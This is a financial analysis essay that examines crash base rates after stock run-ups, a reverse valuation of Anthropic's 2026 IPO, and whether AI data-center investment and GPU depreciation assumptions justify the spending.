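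Greenwood and colleagues know about the problem and adjust their standard errors for run-ups in the same calendar year. The adjustment still treats the run-ups in software in March 1999 and measuring instruments in February 2000 as separate events, though both belonged to the dot-com boom. They write that the evidence "needs to be taken with a grain of salt".

The finding that run-ups raise the risk of a crash holds up fairly well, since even 19% is above the normal 14%. The figure of one half is less precise than people assume when they apply it to AI. The 80% rate for the largest run-ups is even less reliable, because it comes from 12 crashes in only 15 cases.

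### Other ways of counting

A 2015 study by William Goetzmann, a finance professor at Yale, covers a longer period and finds much lower rates. Among national stock markets since the start of the 20th century, those that doubled in a single year, after inflation, had a 6.9% chance of halving in the next year and a 17.2% chance of halving over the next five. An earlier version of the paper put the chance of losing those gains at about 10%.

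Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, define a bubble as a boom followed by a crash that wipes out the whole gain. Their monthly index covers 100 large American companies and excludes dividends. Over 232 years, there were 65 months when the index was at least double its level three years earlier. After ten of those months the index lost the entire gain within five years, and after seven it doubled again.

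In *Nowhere to go but up?*, Yale Alumni Magazine reported this as "just ten" bubble episodes in more than two centuries. But the ten are overlapping months, and Goetzmann and colleagues warn that they may reflect only one or two events. They advise readers to treat precise odds from such counts as "anecdote, not evidence". They also write that further booms outnumbered full reversals at every threshold, but for the largest booms they count seven further booms and ten full reversals.

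Their conclusion that bubbles are extremely rare depends partly on the denominator. Ten out of about 2,700 months is well under 1%. But people worried about AI investment want to know what happens after a boom, and for them the relevant figure is ten out of 65, or 15%.

Crash rates are far higher for single companies. In *Bubble beliefs* (2025), Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied 5,306 American boom-bust episodes between 1980 and 2023. Klement lists the criteria for an episode in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. A share must have more than doubled in the past six months, be rising in the current month, and cost more than five times the company's sales or book value per share. It must then fall by at least half within 24 months.

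| What had risen | What counts as a crash | How often |
|---|---|---|
| American industry, any two-year period | 40% fall within two years | 14% |
| American industry, up 100% in two years and 100 points ahead of the market | 40% fall within two years | 53% |
| National market, doubled in one year | halved in the next year | 6.9% |
| National market, doubled in one year | halved over the next five years | 17.2% |
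| American market, doubled in three years | whole gain lost within five years | 15% of overlapping months |
| Single American share, doubled in six months and expensive | 50% fall within two years | about two thirds |

Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, reports that the likelihood of a crash rose from 67% to 75% when analysts' growth forecasts were one standard deviation more optimistic.

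Much of the spread in the table comes from the definitions. Companies are more volatile than industries, and industries more than countries. A 40% fall is more common than a 50% one. Greenwood and colleagues also measure the fall from the highest later price, whereas a definition that requires a market to lose its whole gain excludes falls from a later peak that leave some of that gain intact. Published base rates that could be applied to AI shares therefore range from 7% to 80%, so a forecaster who uses one should say which market, period and threshold it refers to.

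Studies also disagree on whether a boom makes another boom more likely. Goetzmann and colleagues find that industries that doubled in a year were more likely to crash but also more likely to boom again, and conclude that a boom mainly signals volatility. If they are right, crashes after run-ups are weak evidence of overvaluation, because fairly priced volatile shares also crash often. Greenwood and colleagues find no such increase in further booms. The two teams use different periods and thresholds, and there are too few cases to tell which is right.

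### How long the crash takes

According to Klement, about 75% of the shares in *Bubble beliefs* lost half their value within a year of their peak, and the other 25% took longer. These figures understate how long a crash can take, because the criteria exclude any share that took more than 24 months after the signal to fall that far.

Powell argues from the same paper that bubble warnings are reassuring, since fewer than 10% of press articles about these shares used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". This doesn't follow, because every share in that sample crashed, and warnings could be just as rare for shares that didn't. A fair test would compare how often journalists warned about run-ups that crashed and run-ups that kept going.

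### American chip and software shares

American chip shares probably met the run-up conditions by June 2024. The S&P 500 had risen by 44% over the previous two years, or nearly 50% with dividends, so the industry needed a gain of about 150% to meet them. Nvidia alone added about 175 percentage points to the industry's return, because it made up around a quarter of the industry's market value in June 2022 and its share price then rose roughly eightfold. Shares in Broadcom, another large chip company, more than tripled.

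But the answer depends on which companies belong to the industry. Greenwood and colleagues used a classification that groups chips with communications equipment. If a database puts Apple in that group because of the iPhone, Apple's size and slower growth lower the industry's gain to roughly 120%, and the industry no longer qualifies.

If chip shares qualified, their window closed by June 2026, apparently without a crash. They came closest in early 2025, when Nvidia fell about 37% between January and April at daily closing prices, but only about 22% at the month-end prices the study uses. The fall in AI shares in November 2026 came too late to count. Some of the warning features were present in 2024. About three quarters of Nvidia's two-year gain came in the second year, and the whole market's price-earnings ratio was around 35.

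One run-up without a crash is weak evidence against the rule, because that outcome is 1.7 times as likely if the true crash rate is the normal 14% as it is if the rate is 50%. A crash would have been stronger evidence for the rule, because a crash is 3.6 times as likely at a 50% rate as at 14%.

Chip shares could qualify again from mid-2026. If a run-up met the conditions at the end of June 2026, its window would last until the end of June 2028. In early October 2026 the S&P 500 was about 36% higher than two years before, so chip shares would have needed to gain at least 136% over the same period to qualify.

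Software shares almost certainly didn't qualify in 2024. Microsoft, which dominates the industry, had gained about 75% over the two years to June, and the industry as a whole was far from beating the market by 100 percentage points.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's share index, the KOSPI, depends heavily on Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, which make memory chips for AI data centers. It rose 116% in the first half of 2026, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Kospi Crash* (2026). By late November, its gain for the year had shrunk to 17%. Choi (2026), in *AI trust crisis exposes cracks in Korea's stock market*, attributes the fall to doubts about the returns on AI investment.

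The index peaked at about 9,000 points in June, so a 40% crash meant a fall to about 5,400. At the end of October it was near 5,700, down about 36%, which wasn't yet a crash by this definition. Lee (2026), in *KOSPI tumbles below 5,000 for 1st time in 9 months*, reported a close of 4,968 on 17 November, down about 45%, which was.

By the other definitions the index still hadn't crashed. A halving required a close below about 4,500, and losing all of the year's gain required a fall to about 4,200. Park (2026), in *KOSPI sinks 6% as chip outlook, US tariff concerns weigh*, gives a close of 4,698 on 25 November, down 48%. Two days earlier, as Lee (2026) reported in *Seoul stocks lose 3.3% as AI rout tests gov't rescue plans*, the index briefly touched 4,587, within 2% of a halving, while the government was preparing a fund to support share prices. If that fund keeps the index above 4,500, Korea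 will be recorded as a boom in which the index didn't halve.

The starting date matters even more than the threshold. The index had already doubled over twelve months by the end of January 2026, when it stood at about 5,200. Someone who sold then missed a further rise of more than 70% and had avoided a loss of only 10% by 25 November. To halve from its January level, the index would have to fall to about 2,600.

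The fall also doesn't settle whether shares were overvalued in June. Investors had since received bad news, including new American export controls and forecasts that a growing supply of memory chips would push prices down by 2028. Goldman Sachs cut its target price for SK hynix by 43%, from 3.5 million won to 2 million. A defender of the June price can call this cut a response to worse prospects, but a critic can answer that analysts' targets tend to follow share prices, down as well as up.

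## What Anthropic's share price assumes about its future

Base rates for soaring shares don't account for what each company earns. A reverse valuation works backwards from one company's market price to the revenue and profit needed to justify it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, suits this method because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts first.

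### The price and the accounts

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), that sale and a simultaneous private one valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

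*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a closing price of $97. The reports must use different share counts, because a company worth $1.5 trillion at $83 a share can't be worth $1.3 trillion at $97. Dividing value by price gives about 18 billion shares for the $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion figures, and about 13 billion for the $1.3 trillion figure. The larger count presumably includes shares that staff and lenders can still claim. They would share in future profits, so a valuation should use the larger count, which puts the first day's close at about $1.75 trillion.

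Anthropic's IPO filing shows revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that quarter-over-quarter revenue growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, and that the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million. Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would bring in about $68 billion.

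### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

Suppose an investor buys all of Anthropic for $1.5 trillion, requires a 10% annual return and receives no payouts for ten years. Money that grows by 10% a year multiplies by 2.59 over a decade, so the company would need to be worth about $3.9 trillion in late 2036.

The next step uses the price-earnings ratio, which is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times earnings, Anthropic must earn about $156 billion a year. With a profit margin of 30%, meaning that 30 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after all costs and taxes, it needs revenue of about $520 billion. In general,

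$$R = \frac{V(1+r)^{10}}{M \times m}$$

where $R$ is the revenue needed in ten years, $V$ is today's market value, $r$ is the required return, $M$ is the price-earnings ratio at the end and $m$ is the profit margin.

Raising revenue from the current $68 billion to $520 billion, a 7.6-fold increase, takes growth of about 22.5% a year for ten years. Nvidia earned $120.1 billion on revenue of $215.9 billion in its last full fiscal year (Gerut, 2026), and Anthropic would have to earn about 30% more than Nvidia did. The required revenue rises in proportion to the share price, so an investor who paid $97 on the first day needs it to reach about $610 billion.

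A required return of 8% lowers the figure to about $430 billion, and 12% raises it to about $620 billion. The margin and the price-earnings ratio matter more. The table keeps the required return at 10% and shows the revenue Anthropic would need in 2036.

| Price-earnings ratio in 2036 | 20% margin | 30% margin | 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $1,300 billion | $865 billion | $650 billion |
| 20 | $970 billion | $650 billion | $485 billion |
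| 25 | $780 billion | $520 billion | $390 billion |
| 30 | $650 billion | $430 billion | $325 billion |

A 30% margin after tax is ambitious. If Anthropic pays tax at 25%, it must keep 40% of revenue before tax, so its costs can total at most 60%. Computing power alone cost more than 250% of revenue in an early quarter and has since fallen to 48%, according to *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026). At 48%, only 12% of revenue would be left for staff, sales and all other costs.

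The calculation also assumes that Anthropic issues no more shares. If the number of shares grows by 2% a year, because the company pays staff in shares or sells new ones to fund its computing, the revenue needed rises from $520 billion to about $630 billion. The number of shares seems likely to grow. The Associated Press puts Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, including $70 billion in the next 12 months, which is about as much as the company's annual revenue at the current rate.

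### The price-earnings ratio depends on the required return

Changing the required return while holding the price-earnings ratio at 25, as above, makes the price look less sensitive than it is. Investors who require a higher return in 2036 will pay less for each dollar of profit. The constant-growth formula for the value of a share gives the link:

$$M = \frac{\text{share of profit paid out}}{r - g}$$

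where $g$ is the company's growth rate after 2036. Suppose that Anthropic then pays out 80% of its profit and grows by 5% a year.

| Required return | Revenue needed with a ratio of 25 | Ratio that fits 5% growth | Revenue needed with that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $430 billion | 27 | $405 billion |
| 10% | $520 billion | 16 | $810 billion |
| 12% | $620 billion | 11 | $1,360 billion |

With the ratio adjusted, the revenue needed more than triples when the required return rises from 8% to 12%. An investor who requires 10% throughout and still expects a ratio of 25 in 2036 is assuming growth of 6.8% a year forever after that, which is faster than any economy can sustain. A ratio of 25 could be reasonable if Anthropic is a much safer company by then and investors accept 8%, but that is another assumption about the required return.

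### Which parts anyone can check

Revenue and profit margins can be checked. Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts, so anyone will be able to settle claims like these:

- Anthropic's revenue for 2028 will be at least $190 billion.
- Its after-tax profit will reach 30% of revenue in at least one year before 2037.
- Its revenue for 2036 will be at least $520 billion.

The 2028 threshold comes from Anthropic's own forecast. *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (Reuters, August 2026) reports that the company projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion that year, according to two people familiar with its finances. A company about to sell shares gains from a high forecast, but this one will be easy to compare with the accounts in early 2029. It is about twice what steady growth of 22.5% a year would produce by then. If Anthropic takes in $195 billion in 2028, it needs to grow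 by only about 13% a year afterwards to reach $520 billion in 2036.

The required return never becomes a claim of this kind, because even ten years of share returns would depend too much on luck to reveal it. If a share's yearly return typically varies by 40 percentage points around its average, the ten-year average still has a standard error of about 13 points. Telling an expected return of 8% from one of 12% would take more than a thousand years of data.

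Investors can at least rule out very low required returns. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with US government bonds that pay about 5%. Damodaran gives the company's credit rating as BB+, one step below investment grade, so lenders will want more than 5%. Shareholders will want more than lenders because they get paid last. A required return of 8% is therefore already a low assumption, which makes the share price easier to justify.

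The revenue Anthropic needs varies so much with the assumptions that only an extreme result could settle the argument in hindsight. It needs about $270 billion in 2036 with a required return of 8%, a 40% margin and a ratio of 30, but about $1,550 billion with a required return of 12%, a 20% margin and a ratio of 15. If revenue is below $270 billion, buyers at $83 will almost certainly have overpaid, and if it is above $1,550 billion, they will have got a bargain. Between those figures, people could still disagree, though the actual margin will narrow the range.

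Forecasts of the share price itself are easy to check, but they test how well the forecaster predicted what buyers would pay, not whether buyers paid too much. In June 2026, FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026) gave a median forecast of $1.10 trillion for Anthropic's first-day market value, and the outcome was $1.28 trillion.

### Published valuations and their authors' interests

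The best-known outside valuation comes from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes his models. On 28 October, before the offer price was known, he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion. *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 金融界, lists his main assumptions: revenue of nearly $1 trillion in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, one dollar of investment for every three dollars of added revenue, and a cost of capital (the average return that shareholders and lenders require) of 9.74%. His best case for 2036 revenue is $1.5 trillion and his worst is $200 billion.

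His value is almost the same as the offer price, yet his revenue forecast is nearly twice the $520 billion in the simple sum. Most of the difference comes from tax and the price-earnings ratio. His margin is before tax, and a 25% tax rate reduces it to about 21%. His numbers then correspond to a price-earnings ratio of about 18 in 2036. Because the two calculations reach similar prices from very different assumptions about the company, their agreement is weak evidence that $1.5 trillion is right.

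Two reverse valuations of the $2 trillion price that investors expected over the summer differ for similar reasons. Damodaran's August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), estimate that Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion in ten years to justify that price, or close to $2 trillion if the market takes 15 years to mature. Chan Ahn, quoted in the broker Webull's news feed, puts the required revenue at only $725 billion.

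| Valuation | Company value | Required return | Margin | Revenue needed or forecast for 2036 | Price-earnings ratio that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* | $2 trillion | 10% | 30% after tax | $1.2 trillion | about 14 |
| Ahn, in Webull | $2 trillion | 10% | 25% of revenue as free cash | $725 billion | 25 |
| Damodaran, in 金融界 | $1.48 trillion | 9.74% | 27.5% before tax | about $1 trillion | about 18 |

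Ahn's result is also a little too low, because his own assumptions give about $830 billion. His figures fit a starting value of $1.75 trillion, so he may have subtracted cash that the company holds or will earn in the meantime.

Cape Fear Advisors instead calculate the yearly return for a buyer at the $2 trillion price, assuming that after 2027 Anthropic grows as fast as Alphabet did in its best ten years starting from a revenue of $60 billion. If Anthropic's 2027 revenue is about $82 billion, the return is 2.2% to 4.5%, less than a government bond pays. If it is about $193 billion, the return is 11.4% to 13.9%. This version of the argument can be checked in early 2028, when Anthropic will report its 2027 revenue, rather than in 2036. The company projects revenue of about $50 billion in 2026 and $195 billion in 2028. Steady growth between those figures would mean roughly $100 billion in 2027,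 which is closer to the lower case.

Other analysts compare Anthropic with listed companies instead of forecasting its profits. A longer version of the Reuters story, published on the website of the exchange operator Euronext, names the companies that investors had in mind. The software company Palantir cost 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and the internet company Cloudflare each cost 41.6 times theirs. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, the offer price is about 30 times its 2026 revenue, which looks cheap beside them. But if those companies are mispriced, the comparison is unreliable too, and Palantir is one of the companies in which Sarkar and Wells detected explosive behavior.

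PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, made a bolder comparison when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. It scored AI companies for quality, found that investors were paying $117.7 billion per quality point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion for OpenAI, and concluded that one of the two was mispriced. That conclusion follows only if a company's value is proportional to its PitchBook score. The Palm and 3Com comparison worked without such an assumption because a 3Com share included an indirect stake in Palm shares.

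For the whole market, the most common measure is the price-earnings ratio. In October 2025 Goldman Sachs strategists wrote in *Why We Are Not in a Bubble... Yet* that the seven large technology companies cost about 27 times expected earnings, compared with about 52 times for the seven biggest companies at the dot-com peak. If companies pay out 80% of profits, a ratio of 27 means that the return investors require is three percentage points above long-run growth, while a ratio of 52 means a gap of only one and a half points. Buyers in 2025 therefore needed to be less optimistic than buyers in 2000, but they could still have been wrong. The asset manager GMO, which argued in January 2026 that there was a bubble, has long called a market a bubble when prices are two standard deviations above their long-run trend. Anyone can check that calculation too, but prices can also rise above their trend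 because profits have risen above theirs.

Nearly all of these people have a financial interest in their conclusions. Goldman Sachs earns fees when companies sell shares, Webull when customers trade, and GMO from funds that avoid expensive shares. Damodaran discloses in *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026) that he bought Nvidia shares in 2018, and Nvidia does well when AI companies buy computing power. That gives him a reason for optimism, although in his August slides he also calls the bankers' estimate of a $22 trillion market for SpaceX's AI business "fiction".

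Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, rejects the whole exercise. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he argues that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and that the gap between valuations of $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably reflects a choice between perpetual growth of 3% and 3.5%. He is right about the importance of inputs, but his example is wrong. With a required return of 10%, that half point changes the value by less than 8%, whereas a different revenue forecast can easily change it by half. He values Anthropic at under $1 billion without offering a model. Taken literally, that figure is hard to reconcile with the $112 billion of cash that Anthropic held in mid-2026.

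Damodaran raises the possibility that Anthropic might meet every revenue target and still pay its outside shareholders less than the calculation assumes. That would lower the fundamental value of their shares, which depends only on the cash that reaches shareholders. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes, and the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh other goals against profit.

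### Why uncertainty can justify a high price

The strongest defense of high prices for young technology companies comes from Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi, finance economists at the University of Chicago. Their 2006 paper, *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, argues that there was not necessarily a bubble, because a company's fundamental value rises with uncertainty about its future profitability, even if investors' average expectation stays the same.

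The reason is compounding. Suppose that Anthropic's revenue will grow by either 10% or 35% a year for ten years, with equal probability. The average growth rate is 22.5%, the figure from the simple sum. Revenue would reach about $175 billion at 10% and $1,370 billion at 35%, an average of about $770 billion. If growth were certain to be 22.5%, revenue would reach only $520 billion. With the same margin, price-earnings ratio and required return as before, the company would be worth about $2.2 trillion today in the uncertain case and $1.5 trillion in the certain one.

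So a buyer at $1.5 trillion can expect average growth of only 17.5%, rather than 22.5%. Equal chances of 5% and 30% growth are enough, because they lead to about $110 billion and $940 billion of revenue, which average slightly more than $520 billion. Critics often use a reverse valuation to work out the growth rate that a price requires, then point out that this rate is unlikely. That argument is weaker than it seems, because the price can be fair even when the rate is unlikely.

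A fair price can look far too high later, as with the earlier company that had a 10% chance of success. In the example with 5% and 30%, Anthropic has an even chance of being worth about $0.8 trillion in 2036, in which case someone who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation ten years earlier would have lost nearly half their money.

The defense depends on whether the uncertainty is specific to Anthropic or shared with other companies. Investors who hold shares in many companies can ignore a risk that affects only one, because good and bad surprises cancel out. They require a higher return for a risk that affects everything they own at once. Much of the uncertainty about Anthropic is shared, because if businesses want far less AI than expected, the shares of its suppliers and competitors will fall too, and those shares now make up a large part of the market. Pastor and Veronesi found that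 uncertainty raises prices most when the extra return that investors require on shares is low, so a higher required return removes some of that increase.

Competition is another limit. Several AI companies might each have a fair chance of enormous revenue, but they can't all win the same customers. Damodaran's August slides calculate that if AI product companies are together worth $5 trillion and keep 20% of revenue as profit, they need $5 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years. Anyone defending the companies' valuations has to show that the market is large enough for all their high revenue outcomes combined.

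### Can this defense fail?

Without further evidence, a defender can always assume enough uncertainty to justify any price, just as they can always choose a required return that does. Pastor and Veronesi saw this and looked for a second sign of uncertainty. If investors don't know whether a company will grow by 5% or 30%, each piece of news should change their minds a lot, and the share price should swing widely.

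In the Anthropic example, the company is worth about $0.8 trillion in 2036 in the bad case and about $7 trillion in the good one. Each time investors become one percentage point more confident of the good case, the share price should rise by about 1.6%, so ordinary news should move it by several percent. If the price barely moved for a year, the defense would be hard to maintain, because either investors were fairly sure about growth or no news about it came.

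Pastor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty would justify the Nasdaq's prices at its peak in March 2000. They judged the amount high but plausible, and found that it might also explain why Nasdaq shares were so volatile at the time. Anthropic's first day of trading is also consistent with high uncertainty, since the price fell 13% between the opening trade and the close.

Passing this test is only weak evidence, however, because Shiller would also expect wild price swings as investors got caught up in a story. Only low volatility would count against one of the two accounts.

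Returns are a better test of whether high prices reflect uncertainty or overvaluation. If uncertainty explains the prices, a large group of expensive young companies should earn the required return on average, with a few huge winners making up for many losers. An overvalued group should earn less. Greenwood and colleagues found low returns after price run-ups, which is some evidence against the uncertainty explanation.

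AI companies all depend on demand for AI, so investing in fifty of them is closer to making one bet than fifty. If they all did badly, Pastor and Veronesi's defenders could still say that the good outcome had been possible. The probabilities in their argument can be tested sooner. Someone who justifies valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion by an even chance of 30% growth must also accept an even chance that its yearly revenue rate will pass $110 billion by late 2028, and a forecaster who gives such probabilities for many companies can be scored on all of them.

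## Will AI data centers earn back their cost?

Anthropic pays much of its revenue to the companies that rent it computing power. It should be easier to tell whether those companies are overinvesting than whether a share is overpriced, because audited accounts show what a data center cost and at least part of what it earns. Within the working life of the equipment, readers of those accounts should be able to check a claim that AI spending won't pay off.

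### David Cahn's sum

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, made the best-known attempt. Cahn (2023), in *AI’s $200B Question*, asked how much customers would have to pay for AI products to justify one year's purchases of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems. His sum has three steps:

1. Nvidia was on course to sell $50 billion of GPUs a year.
2. For each dollar spent on a GPU, the buyer spends roughly another dollar on energy to run it, which brings the cost to $100 billion.
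3. The business that uses the GPU needs a 50% margin, so its customers must pay $200 billion.

That is the revenue needed over the chips' lifetime, and it includes no profit for the cloud companies that own them. Cahn compared it with assumed AI revenue of $10 billion a year each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, $5 billion a year each for six other companies, and the $1 billion that OpenAI reportedly earned. These add up to $71 billion. He called the assumptions extremely generous and still estimated a shortfall of $125 billion or more.

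*AI's $600B Question* (Cahn, 2024) repeated the two doublings and found a $500 billion shortfall. The latest version of this calculation is in *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026). The middle column below is the last column divided by four.

| Date | Nvidia's yearly sales rate | Lifetime revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| June 2024 | $150 billion | $600 billion |
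| June 2025 | $210 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | $375 billion | $1,500 billion |

He also gets $1.5 trillion by doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest cloud companies to spend on data centers in 2026. This only weakly confirms the first estimate, because a large part of that spending is Nvidia's revenue.

The second step of the calculation is inconsistent because the extra dollar covered energy in 2023 but buildings and other equipment by 2026. If chips are half of the construction cost alone, electricity is an additional cost and the required revenue is higher. The calculation also leaves out any return for investors who wait years to get their money back.

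Cahn's calculation also makes the revenue gap look too big because it subtracts one year's revenue from a lifetime requirement. That would be right if spending were level, because each year's revenue would then have to support several years' worth of chips at once. But his requirement grew 7.5-fold in less than three years. If each year's requirement is spread over the life of the chips, the four amounts together call for about $520 billion of revenue a year with a six-year life, or $630 billion a year with a five-year life. Anthropic's revenue, at its current rate of about $68 billion a year, would cover about 11% to 13% of that.

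Cahn also never gave a date by which the revenue had to arrive, so no answer to his question could be proved wrong. He came closest to a prediction in 2023, when he claimed that companies were overbuilding GPU capacity, and in 2024, when he observed that the chip shortage had ended and warned of a reset once stockpiles grew large enough.

### Spending and revenue by late 2026

The reset had not come by October 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that month that demand still exceeded what the company could supply, as Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald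 thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

These figures include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Accounting choices can also change the figures. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft would assume its data-center buildings last 25 years instead of 15, so some future leases will count as operating costs instead of capital expenditure. This cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion, though its total planned spending stayed the same. Anyone who bets on a capital expenditure figure should therefore say which accounting rules apply.

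The four companies are now paying for the data centers from their cash reserves or by borrowing. Their free cash flow, the cash they generate minus their capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. This doesn't show overinvestment, since any company that builds quickly has to spend money before the new capacity brings in revenue.

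Revenue has grown much faster than Cahn's early posts suggested. Anthropic wasn't on his 2023 list, and it now takes in almost as much as he had generously assumed for all eleven companies on it. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) put its AI revenue at over $37 billion a year, up 123%. Spending on all cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026), and Google Cloud's sales doubled, but much of that computing has nothing to do with AI. Cahn now sees a clearer path to making money from data centers, though he thinks earning back their cost will take another advance as big as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

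### JPMorgan's $650 billion

The investment bank JPMorgan estimated that earning a 10% return on the AI investments it expected through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", or about $35 a month from every iPhone user, Tom's Hardware reported in November 2025. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) repeated the estimate in January, alongside a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $533 billion in 2026. The four companies above now plan to spend about $200 billion more than that. By June, JPMorgan had raised its estimate of worldwide AI spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

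Revenue of $650 billion a year forever is worth $6.5 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. That would more than cover $5 trillion of investment if the equipment never wore out and cost nothing to run. But servers wear out, so the result depends on how long they last.

### How long the chips last

Suppose a company spends $K$ on servers that bring in the same amount of cash, after running costs, in each of $n$ years. To recover its money with a return of $r$, it needs

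$$A = \frac{rK}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

every year. This is the formula for the payments on a mortgage. The table applies it to $100 billion of servers and a 10% return. It also shows depreciation, the part of the purchase price that accountants count as a cost each year. Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which divides the price equally over the equipment's expected life.

| Working life | Cash needed each year | Depreciation each year |
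|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $40 billion | $33 billion |
| 4 years | $32 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 years | $26 billion | $20 billion |
| 6 years | $23 billion | $17 billion |

An owner who expects six years of use and gets three needs 75% more cash each year than planned. No plausible error about the required return raises the amount needed by as much. With six years of use, a required return of 15% instead of 10% raises it only to about $26 billion a year.

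Alphabet puts about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking and the rest into data centers. If JPMorgan's $5 trillion were divided the same way, and the equipment lasted six years and the buildings 25, the owners would need about $940 billion a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff, to earn a 10% return. If the equipment lasted only three years, they would need about $1.5 trillion. These figures are rough because the $5 trillion would be spent over several years, but they suggest that JPMorgan's estimate of $650 billion a year is too low.

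Old chips also earn less than new ones, even while they still work. If the cash from servers falls by a quarter each year over a six-year life, they must bring in $39 billion in the first year for every $100 billion spent, falling to $9 billion in the sixth. That first-year figure is nearly as high as for servers that earn a steady amount and stop working after three years. Investors should therefore ask how much chips earn in their later years as well as how long they last.

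### Michael Burry's $176 billion

The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crisis, argued that large technology companies would overstate their profits by assuming their chips last longer than they do. In November 2025 he estimated that these companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). According to *The Useful Life Question*, he named five companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and expected Oracle's 2028 earnings to be overstated by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%.

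His argument starts from the assumed useful lives, which most of these companies had lengthened. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists the current useful lives from annual reports for all the companies below except Oracle.

| Company | Assumed life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | two to six years | from four to six in 2022 |
| Alphabet | generally six years | from four to six in 2023 |
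| Amazon | six years, five for some | from five to six in 2024, some back to five in 2025 |
| Oracle | six years | from five to six in 2024 |
| Meta | five to 5.5 years | most to 5.5 in 2025 |

Nvidia argued in a memo to analysts that its customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long. It said its A100 chips from 2020 still run at high utilization and earn good margins, well past the two to three years that critics claim. Webull's *How Fast Does an AI Chip Depreciate* quotes the passage. Burry stood by his analysis, according to The American Bazaar.

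Whether old chips earn enough depends on rents, which can fall a long way while every chip stays busy, so high utilization is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a chip cost $30,000, costs $3,000 a year to run and brings in $4,000 in its sixth year. The owner is better off running it all the time, because switching it off would lose $1,000 that year. But depreciation over six years is $5,000 a year, so the accounts show a $4,000 loss on the chip for that year.

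Alpine Macro's analysts, as summarized by Fortune (2025), gave better reasons to expect chips to have long useful lives. Software updates can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Answering users' questions, unlike training new models, often doesn't need the latest chip, and Google still fully uses some of its own AI chips that are seven or eight years old. But what an old chip can earn also depends on competition from new ones. Cahn argued in 2024 that the market underestimated this competition, because Nvidia's next chip would offer 2.5 times the performance for 25% more money.

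Companies have revised their estimates of how long equipment lasts in both directions. From 1 January 2025, Amazon cut the estimated life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development. This added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year. On the same day, Meta lengthened the estimated lives of most of its equipment, which reduced its depreciation by $2.9 billion. Amazon's change gives Burry's argument a little support, especially because it lowered the company's reported profit, but $1.4 billion a year is far less than his figure of $176 billion.

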